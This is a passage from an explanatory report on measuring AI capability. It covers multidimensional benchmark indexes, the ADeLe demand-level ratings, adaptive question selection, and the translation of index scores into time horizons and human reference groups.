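| Four axes, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

Four axes predict far better than one even without the two assumptions, so the case for more than one dimension doesn't depend on them. The assumptions are needed to choose the axes, because only the version with both produced the same four every time.

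The gain of 1,000 probably overstates how much adding axes would improve an index of only AI models. The table includes people and the benchmarks they find easy, which is where a single axis fails. The lab also gave each effort setting of a model its own row. When the program predicts a missing score for one setting, the same model's scores at other settings stay in the data, and a fit with more axes can use them in more ways. Leaving out all of a model's settings together would be a harder test.

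The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on one of them:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA science questions, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology |
| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question-answering tests |

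Legacy QA may reflect the history of testing more than an ability. Testers last ran its eight most typical benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier. No frontier model has scores on them, so recent models' positions on this axis come from the assumptions. The lab therefore left the axis out of its forecasts.

Although the ten final runs agreed on the axes, four of them placed the human groups differently. On average, these four put people 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 1.6 units higher on Legacy QA than the other six did. They also placed 18 older or small models differently on the agentic axis. With a loading of 1 and no guessing, a drop of 2.7 units lowers an expected score from 50% to 6%. In the six runs, the best models have probably passed average people on Fluid Intelligence, but in the four they haven't. Both sets of runs fit the recorded scores equally well, and there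 are too few measurements of people to tell which set is right.

The lab also found that actual scores fell near the middle of its prediction intervals too often, which suggests the intervals were too wide. For example, 80% intervals are too wide if they contain 95% of the scores. If the lab checked scores it had already used in the fit, some of this would be expected, and the intervals could still be too narrow for new models.

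### What the first factor means

The four-axis model shows that one dimension leaves out some information, but every study above found that scores strongly tend to rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, fits the contingent picture. Early large language models fit the deep one, because training them to predict web text made them better than specialized programs at many language tasks.

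One general ability and several separate abilities can produce similar score tables, because newer and larger models do better at almost everything in either case. Suppose that average scores on each of two benchmarks rise from 40% to 60% to 80% over three years. Within each year, models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points on each benchmark and are uncorrelated between the two. Across all three years, the benchmarks correlate at 0.91, and the first principal component explains 96% of the variance. Within any single year, it explains only 50%, the minimum for two benchmarks.

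Comparing models of similar age and size is one way to separate the explanations. If the models that are better at mathematics are also better at programming, something besides general progress connects the two skills. Several studies have done part of this comparison.

Krakauer removed the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he removed it, all ten correlations between pairs of the five benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. If the five benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain about 20% in a large sample of models. However, the sample had only 19 models, and a straight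 line doesn't fully remove the effect of release date if progress sped up or slowed down.

Krakauer also analyzed models from separate periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. This could mean that models have become more specialized since developers began training them to reason at length. But four models yield at most three components, so the first always explains at least a third of the variance. Krakauer also says that so few models can't confirm a second factor.

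Years of progress are unlikely to explain most of the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. The factor was strong even though half of the models in their larger sample were submitted to the public repository within about 99 days of one another. Some of the models may have been built on older ones, however, so their submission dates may not reflect their age.

The models varied widely in parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. Parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so a linear fit on size would explain about 29% of the variation in general ability. Ability rose steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that.

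Kearns included model size in the analysis. He used the scores of 4,395 open models, with less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. He compared ordinary factor analysis with a version in which the logarithm of the parameter count influences each ability. He also corrected the scores for guessing and used a logistic curve. The new version fitted better and no longer had the dominant factor, so he concludes that this factor was probably a stand-in for size. The new version's ability estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a method based on PCA and scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's size and its performance.

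This conflicts with Ilić and Gignac's data, in which size seems to explain only part of the general factor. The two studies used different tests and samples. Kearns used parts of a single benchmark, while Ilić and Gignac used mostly exam questions. Ilić and Gignac also removed near-copies of the same model, while Kearns removed only models with incomplete results. The difference in samples may not matter much, because Ilić and Gignac got similar results from larger samples with more near-copies.

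None of these studies matched models on both date and size, so the question remains open. Even a matched comparison would have limits. If larger models do better because size improves one shared ability, matching on size removes much of the variation in that ability, so the factor could disappear even if the deep picture is correct. The factor could also remain if the contingent picture is correct, because a developer with better researchers and more money can improve every skill separately.

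A better test would use tasks that developers haven't prepared for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data and checking whether its scores still follow general capability. But outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on, and benchmarks where the best models do badly tend to get the most attention. Someone who picks an unusual benchmark after seeing such results would underestimate how general the models' capability is. An experimenter could avoid both problems by training copies of one model on different subjects and testing every copy on all the subjects.

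### Choosing between an index and a profile

One number should be the default for tracking progress over several years, comparing models that share few benchmarks, and estimating the capability of models with only a few scores. For these uses, having many linked benchmarks matters more than detail. Whoever compiles the index should also publish the residuals (the differences between models' actual scores and the scores the index predicts), grouped by developer and subject, so that readers can see where the index is misleading.

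A domain index is the better choice when three conditions hold:

- The decision concerns one field, such as software engineering.
- The field has several benchmarks that don't share tasks and on which the models score in the middle of the range.
- On held-out scores from that field, the domain index predicts better than the general one by clearly more than the standard error of the difference.

If the last condition fails, the general index is the better guide even within the field, because it uses more data.

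A profile of several abilities is worth reporting when rankings reverse from one kind of task to another, as they do when people are compared with language models, or when strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. For a profile, every test-taker needs several scores for each ability, and repeated fits should agree on the abilities and on the compared models' levels of each. If the fits disagree, the compiler should report the individual benchmark scores, grouped by subject.

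## Predicting single tasks from the abilities they demand

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Someone who knows only this average has to predict the same 79.8% chance of success for the easiest AIME problem and the hardest. A capability index has a similar limitation because it predicts scores on whole benchmarks, while a user who wants to give a model a particular job needs a prediction for that job.

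Two methods work with individual questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate the abilities each question demands, so they can predict performance on questions no model has answered yet (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues give a new model a few questions chosen to be informative and predict its scores on tests that other models have already taken (*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, 2026).

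### Rating the demands

Zhou and colleagues define the abilities in advance, using 18 scales, instead of deriving them from scores and labeling them afterward, as in the four-axis model. The *ADELE technical blog* explains their premise that all tasks, however many there are, draw on a moderate number of basic capabilities, which people, animals and machines have to different degrees.

| Group | Scales |
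|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modeling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | everyday life, applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality (how unusual the question is), volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

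Atypicality and volume affect scores but not the kind of thinking required. A model may have memorized a common question, and doing ten easy additions without a mistake is harder than doing one. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. About one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question, and about one in 10,000 can answer a level 5 question. More precisely, a question is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it, but a group of 100 doesn't. For example, if 1% of people can answer a question, the chance is 63% for a group of 100 and almost 100% for a group of 1,000, so the question is at level 3.

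This common definition is supposed to make a 4 in logic comparable to a 4 in chemistry. But Zhou and colleagues set the levels by judgment, with the help of education statistics, and didn't test the questions on people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calibrate questions against the world population.

Rating thousands of questions on 18 scales would take people a long time, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, do it. The model received one rubric and one question at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a level. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions, which came from 20 benchmarks and covered 63 kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

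To check the ratings, three of five human raters scored each of 900 sampled question-and-scale pairs. They discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus and settled small ones by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues' agreement index is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for ratings that vary as much as random ones, and researchers usually accept 0.7. Before discussion, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. At 0.86, two ratings on the six-level scale can still typically differ by about one level. All five raters had co-written the paper, so people relying only on the written rubrics might agree less.

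### From answers to an ability profile

The next step is to run an AI model on the rated questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. For the natural-science curve, Zhou and colleagues drop every question with a higher level on another scale. Otherwise, a question with easy science but hard mathematics could make the model look weak in science. This left 3,785 questions for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

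They then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates. The model's ability is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for this Llama model in natural science. Unlike a benchmark score, this number doesn't depend much on the mix of easy and hard questions. The model got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower that score to below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same.

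Formally, ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upward. If the curve is 1/(1 + e^(k(x − a))), where a is the 50% point and k is the steepness, the area is ln(1 + e^(ka))/k. With a = 4.3 and k = 1, the ability is 4.31. The area is always positive, so even a very weak model has a positive ability.

Estimates for the strongest models are less reliable. The fit assumes that success falls to zero at level 20 and gives this assumption half of the total weight. A model that succeeds on most level 5 questions gets an ability above 5, where no questions test it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which follows models over time with the same scales, also warns that the lack of questions above level 5 weakens these estimates.

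The 18 abilities form the model's profile. Zhou and colleagues compared the profiles of 15 models, from OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. Reasoning models also did better at modeling other minds, but this result comes from only about 300 questions. Each profile uses only that model's own answers, so testing a new model doesn't change older profiles, whereas refitting the ECI can change past scores.

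The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score could have several causes.

### A task with three demands

One of the rated questions is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it at level 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), level 4 for natural sciences and level 3 for logical reasoning. Suppose two models have the abilities below and all curves have a steepness of 1. The demand levels are real, but the models are invented, and the example ignores the question's other demands. Each percentage is a model's chance of meeting one demand, considered on its own.

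| Demand | Level | Ability of P | Chance for P | Ability of Q | Chance for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 5 | 4.2 | 31% | 5.8 | 69% |
| Natural sciences | 4 | 4.8 | 69% | 5.5 | 82% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 6.0 | 95% | 3.5 | 62% |

P will probably fail because it lacks medical knowledge. Q is more likely to succeed, and its weak point is reasoning. If the user adds the relevant medical facts to the prompt, the applied-science demand falls from 5 to 2, and P's chance of meeting it rises to 90%. P's lowest chance on any demand is then 69%, for natural sciences. Q's lowest is still 62%, because the added facts don't help it reason. P is now probably the better choice, a reversal that a general index could not have predicted.

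The profile alone doesn't determine the overall chance of success. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, P has a 31% chance on the original question and Q has 62%. If a model must meet every demand and the chances are independent, multiplying them gives 20% for P and 35% for Q. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a program on each model's results to learn how to combine the demands.

### Predicting success on new questions

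The program is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses a question's 18 demand levels and unguessability to estimate the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a random forest whose input is an average of numerical codes for the question's words. The other is a small Llama model that they trained to predict success directly.

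They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Coin flips give 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. They measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between predicted and actual success rates. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. Both figures are averages that give more weight to more accurate AI models.

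| Predictor | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Word codes | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on demand levels are no more accurate than those of the trained Llama model, but they are better calibrated. Their advantage is larger on benchmarks the predictor hasn't seen. A predictor that relies on wording can learn that a model does well on questions phrased like those in one benchmark, but this doesn't help it predict results on another.

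The advantage of using demand levels almost disappears for some reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.83 with demand levels and 0.74 with the trained Llama model. For o1, the figures were 0.71 and 0.70. Today's leading models also reason at length, so the average in the table may be too optimistic for them. The predictions for o1 were still well calibrated, so they would be more useful for estimating its score on a whole set of questions than for choosing which questions to give it.

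In the supplement to the version that appeared in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that six of the 19 numbers predict almost as well as the full set, with AUROC typically falling by 0.01 to 0.03. For o1 on new benchmarks, the six reached 0.74, slightly better than the 0.71 the full set had reached in 2025. They also found that atypicality, volume and unguessability predict fairly well on their own. Some of the method's success therefore comes from how familiar, long or guessable a question is, and a high AUROC doesn't prove that the scales for reasoning or knowledge actually measure those abilities.

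### What the ratings could miss

The rubrics describe what makes a question hard for people, but machines can have other difficulties. Zhou and colleagues note that language models can solve very hard mathematics problems and still fail at some basic arithmetic. A model may also answer one version of a question correctly and fail a slightly reworded one, although both would normally get the same ratings.

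The random forest can correct for part of this because it learns from machines' results. If a model does badly on questions that people find easy, the forest can learn to predict failure on them, but only if their ratings differ from those of other questions.

Zhou and colleagues mainly attribute the weaker predictions on new benchmarks to gaps in the data. Their 20 benchmarks don't cover all combinations of demands and contain few questions hard enough for the best models. The researchers expect broader data to make predictions as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones. Adding benchmarks that fill the gaps would test this hypothesis. If the AUROC doesn't rise, the rubrics probably lack an important demand.

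The battery also contains only text questions whose answers a program can check. The scales leave out vision and robotics, and the questions don't require a model to use tools or carry out a long computer task. A profile is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to do such work.

Another concern is that the study used GPT-4o in several roles. It rated the demands, helped to remove faulty questions, graded answers alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was one of the models tested. If it rated questions as demanding because it couldn't answer them, the ratings would predict its failures too well. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.88. But it was also the most predictable under the two methods that didn't use its ratings, so the ratings probably aren't the main reason. The choice of questions may have made it more predictable,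 because Zhou and colleagues removed the roughly 12% on which the two graders didn't clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer.

Zhou and colleagues reply that errors by the annotator and the graders add noise, so the method's true predictive power is higher than their results show. This is right for random errors, but errors that GPT-4o shares with other language models could make the ratings look more accurate than they are. The 2026 supplement offers a partial check by comparing GPT-4o with two annotators from other developers, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model. But all language models learn from similar text, so human raters who had no part in writing the rubrics would provide a stronger test.

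Other researchers can reuse the scales without repeating that test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for instance, uses the rubrics in a study of models' propensities, meaning how they tend to behave rather than what they can do. A full replication would need new raters, recent reasoning models and benchmarks outside the original battery.

### Choosing questions one at a time

Running a new model on 16,108 questions is expensive, and many of the answers add little information. Adaptive testing, which some exams for people already use, chooses each question based on the previous answers. The test-taker gets a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer.

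Krumdick and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, called WILD. It contains the results of 65 models on 109,564 questions from 27 benchmarks, with every model tested on every question. The questions belong to 163 tasks, where a task is a set of similar questions, such as those on world religions in MMLU. The probability that a model answers question x correctly is

p = σ(α_x(θ_g + k_x · θ − δ_x)).

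Here θ_g is the model's general ability, θ is a short list of more specific abilities, and k_x holds the question's loadings on those specific abilities. Each question has its own difficulty δ_x and slope α_x, which work as in the fit for whole benchmarks. Like the four-axis model, this is a multidimensional IRT model, but it adds a general factor.

A question gives the most information about a model when the outcome is most uncertain. For a single ability, the information is α²p(1 − p), where α is the slope and p is the chance of success. With a slope of 1, this is 0.25 for a question with a 50% chance of success and 0.02 for one with a 98% chance, so one question of the first kind gives about as much information as 13 of the second. Doubling the slope quadruples the information at a given p.

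With several abilities, the program also has to account for how uncertain its estimate of each one is. Suppose the variance of the estimate is 1 for a model's mathematics ability and 0.1 for its reading ability, and both matter equally for the tasks we want to predict. A mathematics question with an information value of 0.25 lowers the first variance from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. An equally informative reading question lowers the second from 0.1 to 1/(10 + 0.25), or about 0.098. The mathematics question reduces the total variance about 80 times as much, so the program selects it first. If the target tasks required only reading, the program would select the reading question. Krumdick and colleagues use a version of this rule called V-optimality, which selects the question that most reduces the expected uncertainty of the predictions.

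They tested the method by fitting it to 55 models and treating the other 10 as new, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The program questioned each new model on some tasks, then predicted its average scores on 112 others. The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the actual scores came from only 128 questions per task. If a model's true success rate were 50%, even a prediction of exactly 50% would miss its score on 128 questions by about 3.5 points on average.

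When Krumdick and colleagues chose all the questions in advance, IRT with a single ability did about as well as their method, which models several abilities, for tests of up to 32 questions. Their method had a clearer lead when the choice of questions adapted to each model. With 1,024 questions chosen in advance, a simple regression for each target task did better than either, so their method is most useful when a model can be tested on only a few questions.

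The number of questions is also a poor measure of cost. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. With GPT-4o, an average question from one task about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide each question's information by the number of tokens that earlier models needed for it. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points by about 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Asking only the cheapest questions didn't work well, because many of them are uninformative.

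Although the 112 tasks were new to the tested models, the 55 other models had already answered their questions, and the program needed those answers to estimate difficulties and loadings. It therefore can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken. It needs only 16 questions because it starts by assuming that a new model resembles the earlier ones, so a model with an unusual mix of strengths would need more. The main analysis left out reasoning models, though Krumdick and colleagues say a preliminary check suggests their results apply to these too.

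An error of 7 points in a task's average score also doesn't mean that the method predicts single answers well. If a model scores 50% on a task, the method could predict that score exactly without being able to predict which half of the questions the model will fail.

### The data both methods need

Developers usually publish only total scores, which are enough for an index like the ECI but not for these methods. Krumdick and colleagues ran all 65 models themselves and published the answers. Anyone who wants to add a model has to be able to run it.

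The demand scales need less data, because a profile requires answers from only one model. Zhou and colleagues offer a reduced set of 6,179 questions that yields nearly the same profiles, though they recommend the full set for final results. A company could predict success on private tasks by having a language model rate them, without having to publish the tasks or run them on dozens of models.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the demand levels could also guide adaptive testing. This would help with new benchmarks, where Krumdick and colleagues' method can't be used until other models have answered the questions. The ratings could provide a first estimate of each question's difficulty, and testers could correct it as answers come in.

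## Translating index points into something concrete

An ECI of 166 means nothing by itself, because Epoch AI chose the scale's zero and unit for convenience. To interpret it, readers have to relate it to something familiar: well-known models, scores on a particular test, the length of tasks the model can complete, or the results of people who took the same tests.

### Distance between familiar models

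Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", because many people have used both models. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one jump is 1.05 units. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is 53% of a jump above GPT-4. Epoch AI later put GPT-4 at 125.7, o1-mini at 136.8 and GPT-5 at about 150, which makes a jump roughly 24 points and places o1-mini 46% of a jump above GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra, at 166, is about two-thirds of a jump above GPT-5, though its score comes from a later fit.

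This helps someone who remembers the older upgrade and wants to know whether a new one is of similar size. It doesn't help much with models far more capable than the ones people know. Ho and colleagues point out that if a future system were two jumps ahead of the current best, we still wouldn't know which tasks to expect it to do. People's impressions of a model also depend on its speed and price, which the index leaves out.

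### Expected scores on particular tests

We can also put an index value into a benchmark's equation to get the expected score. Epoch AI plots these curves for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates the AIME competition. The table shows actual scores from the data behind the curves, grouped by ECI. The last row shows GPT-5 at two effort settings.

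| ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 to 114 | 54–84% | | |
| 125 to 127 | 91–92% | 1–7% | |
| 129 to 131 | | 6–29% | 0–1% |
| 139 to 141 | | 53–78% | 3–11% |
| about 150 | | 87–91% | 25–27% |

The average score on OTIS Mock AIME is 13% for models with an ECI around 130 and 69% for those around 140. On the logit scale, these scores are −1.9 and 0.8. The logit rises by 2.7 over ten ECI points, so a logistic curve through both points has a slope of 0.27 and reaches 50% at an ECI of 137. For a model at 136, the logit is 0.27 × (136 − 137), or −0.27, which gives an expected score of 43%.

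A single result can be far from the curve. For example, two models near 136 have ECI values that differ by only 0.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, scored 22%, while a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%.

Epoch AI draws a 90% interval around each curve by repeatedly resampling the scores at random, refitting the index each time, and taking the middle 90% of the resulting expected scores. The interval shows how uncertain the *average* score is at a given ECI, and Epoch AI warns that individual models may fall outside it. More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't reduce the gap between models like these two.

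The same gain in ECI corresponds to different score gains on different benchmarks. Going from 130 to 140 adds about 56 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME but only about six on FrontierMath. On GSM8K, models near 126 already score above 90%, leaving little room for improvement. A benchmark is therefore most useful for interpreting an ECI gain when the models in question score in the middle of its range.

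Expected scores are most useful for benchmarks a model hasn't taken. If its score on a benchmark was used in the fit, the score expected from its ECI is partly based on that same score. An expected score is still a test score, which has to be related to real work in some other way.

### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR's time horizon is closer to ordinary work. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the 50% horizon, which had an R² of 0.85 on held-out models, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond.

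They tried to fit such a line for each of their 38 benchmarks. Twenty had fewer than five models with both a score and a time horizon, too few for the analysis. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. LiveBench, which covers mixed subjects, and SWE-bench Verified both had a negative R².

FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 came from about ten models, which leaves about four for the test. Five other benchmarks beat the index. None of the six had more than 13 models, about half the number available for the index. When 18 benchmarks are tried on such small samples, a few will probably do very well by luck. A fair comparison would test the index and FrontierMath on the same models.

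The index predicts horizons well partly because newer models have both higher capability and longer horizons. But scores on single benchmarks also rise over time, so this alone doesn't explain why the index predicts better than most of them. It would be useful to know how well release date alone predicts the horizon.

The fitted line gives

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

in minutes, where C is capability on Ho and colleagues' scale. For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, and the predicted horizon is 181 minutes, or about three hours. METR's table from January 2026 gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, so the prediction is 15% too low. However, Ho and colleagues fitted the line to results from METR's previous task suite. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the old figure was about 138 minutes, and against that the prediction is 31% too high. Both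 errors are less than half a doubling. GPT-5 may also have been one of the models used to fit the line, in which case the comparison is not an independent test.

One unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40, so doubling the horizon takes 0.19 units. If the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI, as in Epoch AI's data, one unit is about 24 ECI points and a doubling takes about 4.5 points. Epoch AI gives a similar rule of thumb, that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling when it launched the ECI.

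Small differences in the conversion rule matter more over larger gaps. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5. At five points per doubling, that is 3.2 doublings, which turns GPT-5's 214-minute time horizon into 33 hours. At 4.5 points per doubling, the result is 42 hours. Both figures exceed the 16 hours up to which METR considered its old suite reliable, so little data supports the line there.

The prediction can also be wrong for a model with unusual strengths. In December 2025, Aigazine reported that Epoch AI had used the ECI to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, with an R² of 0.92. But METR's figure for Opus 4.5, cited in Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), is 293 minutes, or 4.9 hours, nearly twice the prediction. This may be because METR's tasks mostly involve software,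 and Claude models tend to be better at software than their general ECI implies.

Fitting a separate line for each developer would avoid this error. Anthropic publishes its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* extracted the values from a chart and found an R² above 0.99 with the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. It predicted a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. But a close fit to a few models from one company is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of later models.

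A line of this kind also applies to only one version of an index. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated the score from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the earlier models' scores changed slightly too. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* therefore had to recalculate the line, because putting the new scores into the old formula would have mixed two scales.

### Groups of people as reference points

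In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on the single scale. It took human scores from published studies, entered each group of people in the table as if it were another AI model, and estimated each group's capability from the fit.

| Group | Capability | Scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
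| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

In this fit, Claude 3 Opus is just above the skilled generalists, Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with the domain experts, and GPT-5, at 2.81, is between the experts and the committee. The lab concludes that the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025.

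Some of these scores are poor measures of the groups they represent. In mathematics, the skilled generalists' 40% comes from one computer science PhD student, and the top performers' 90% comes from one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both attempted problems from all levels of the MATH benchmark, but the lab entered their scores under Level 5, the hardest. The experts' MMLU score is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The committee's finance score is the rate at which experts agreed with one another rather than a test result.

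The lab obtained this order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The difficulty estimates come mainly from AI models' scores, so a test that most models fail counts as hard even if almost anyone can pass it. Three volunteers scored 100% on VPCT, the test of visual physics, and nonspecialists averaged 84% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Researchers had tested generalists and experts mostly on academic subjects.

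An invented example shows how average people can be ranked above experts. Suppose models do so badly on a puzzle test that its difficulty comes out at 2.5, while a science exam has a difficulty of 2.0. Both have a slope of 2. Average people score 90% on the puzzles, which puts them 1.1 units above the test's difficulty, at 3.6. Experts score 75% on the exam, which puts them at 2.55. The equation then predicts that average people would score 96% on the science exam, when in reality most would have to guess.

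The mistake would become obvious if average people took the exam, but even with better data a single scale wouldn't work, because the test that is harder for people is the easier one for models. The lab also tried replacing missing human scores with its own estimates. This moved most of the expert groups back above average people, but average people still ranked too high.

Leaving out the eight benchmarks solves the problem by restricting the comparison to technical and scientific tests, where largely the same things are hard for people and models. The claim that models have surpassed domain experts applies only to such tests. One reader objected that it can't be true more broadly, since average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The lab had warned that an expert-level score doesn't mean a model can replace an expert, because benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context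 and long projects that need repeated revision.

### Are equal steps on the scale equal steps in capability?

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, may not be linear in ECI points.

Lewis disputes the claim of linearity. He argues that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much without further assumptions. Each degree on a Celsius thermometer is the same increase in temperature, so it makes sense to say that warming has sped up. It wouldn't make sense on a scale that shows only which of two things is hotter. Lewis thinks that measures of AI capability are closer to this second kind of scale.

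Suppose the second column of the table below gives the index value of each year's best model. We then compress the scale by halving every distance above 130.

| Year | Original scale | Gain | Compressed scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | | 116 | |
| 2 | 123 | 7 | 123 | 7 |
| 3 | 130 | 7 | 130 | 7 |
| 4 | 144 | 14 | 137 | 7 |
| 5 | 158 | 14 | 144 | 7 |

Progress becomes twice as fast after year 3 on the original scale but stays constant on the compressed scale, although the models rank in the same order on both.

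It is hard to tell from benchmark scores which scale is right. For example, a benchmark might have a difficulty of 144 and a slope of 0.1 on the original scale. If we give it a difficulty of 137 and a slope of 0.2 on the compressed scale, both scales predict scores of 20%, 50% and 80% for the models of years 3, 4 and 5. The predictions differ only for the first two years, which are 6% and 11% on the original scale and 1% and 6% on the compressed one. Chance or a flawed question could easily hide a five-point difference on one benchmark.

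We can tell the two scales apart only by assuming that every benchmark has the same logistic curve, apart from its position and slope. Lewis doubts this assumption, which would mean, for example, that on every benchmark a rise from 22% to 37% reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Without the assumption, any stretching of the scale that preserves the order of the models fits equally well, because we can replace each capability C with g(C), where g is any increasing function, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match without changing any predicted score.

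Lewis concedes that changing the shape of the shared curve wouldn't alter the broad picture, and he calculates that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. He is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers aim new tests at the differences between current and upcoming frontier models, so the tests used at the top of the scale may differ systematically from those lower down. He suspects this contributed to the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

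He also argues that even equal gains in test performance might not be equal gains in what people care about. An autopilot may be useless until it eliminates the last fraction of a percent of its errors, while a system that makes scientific discoveries could be transformative even if it rarely succeeds.

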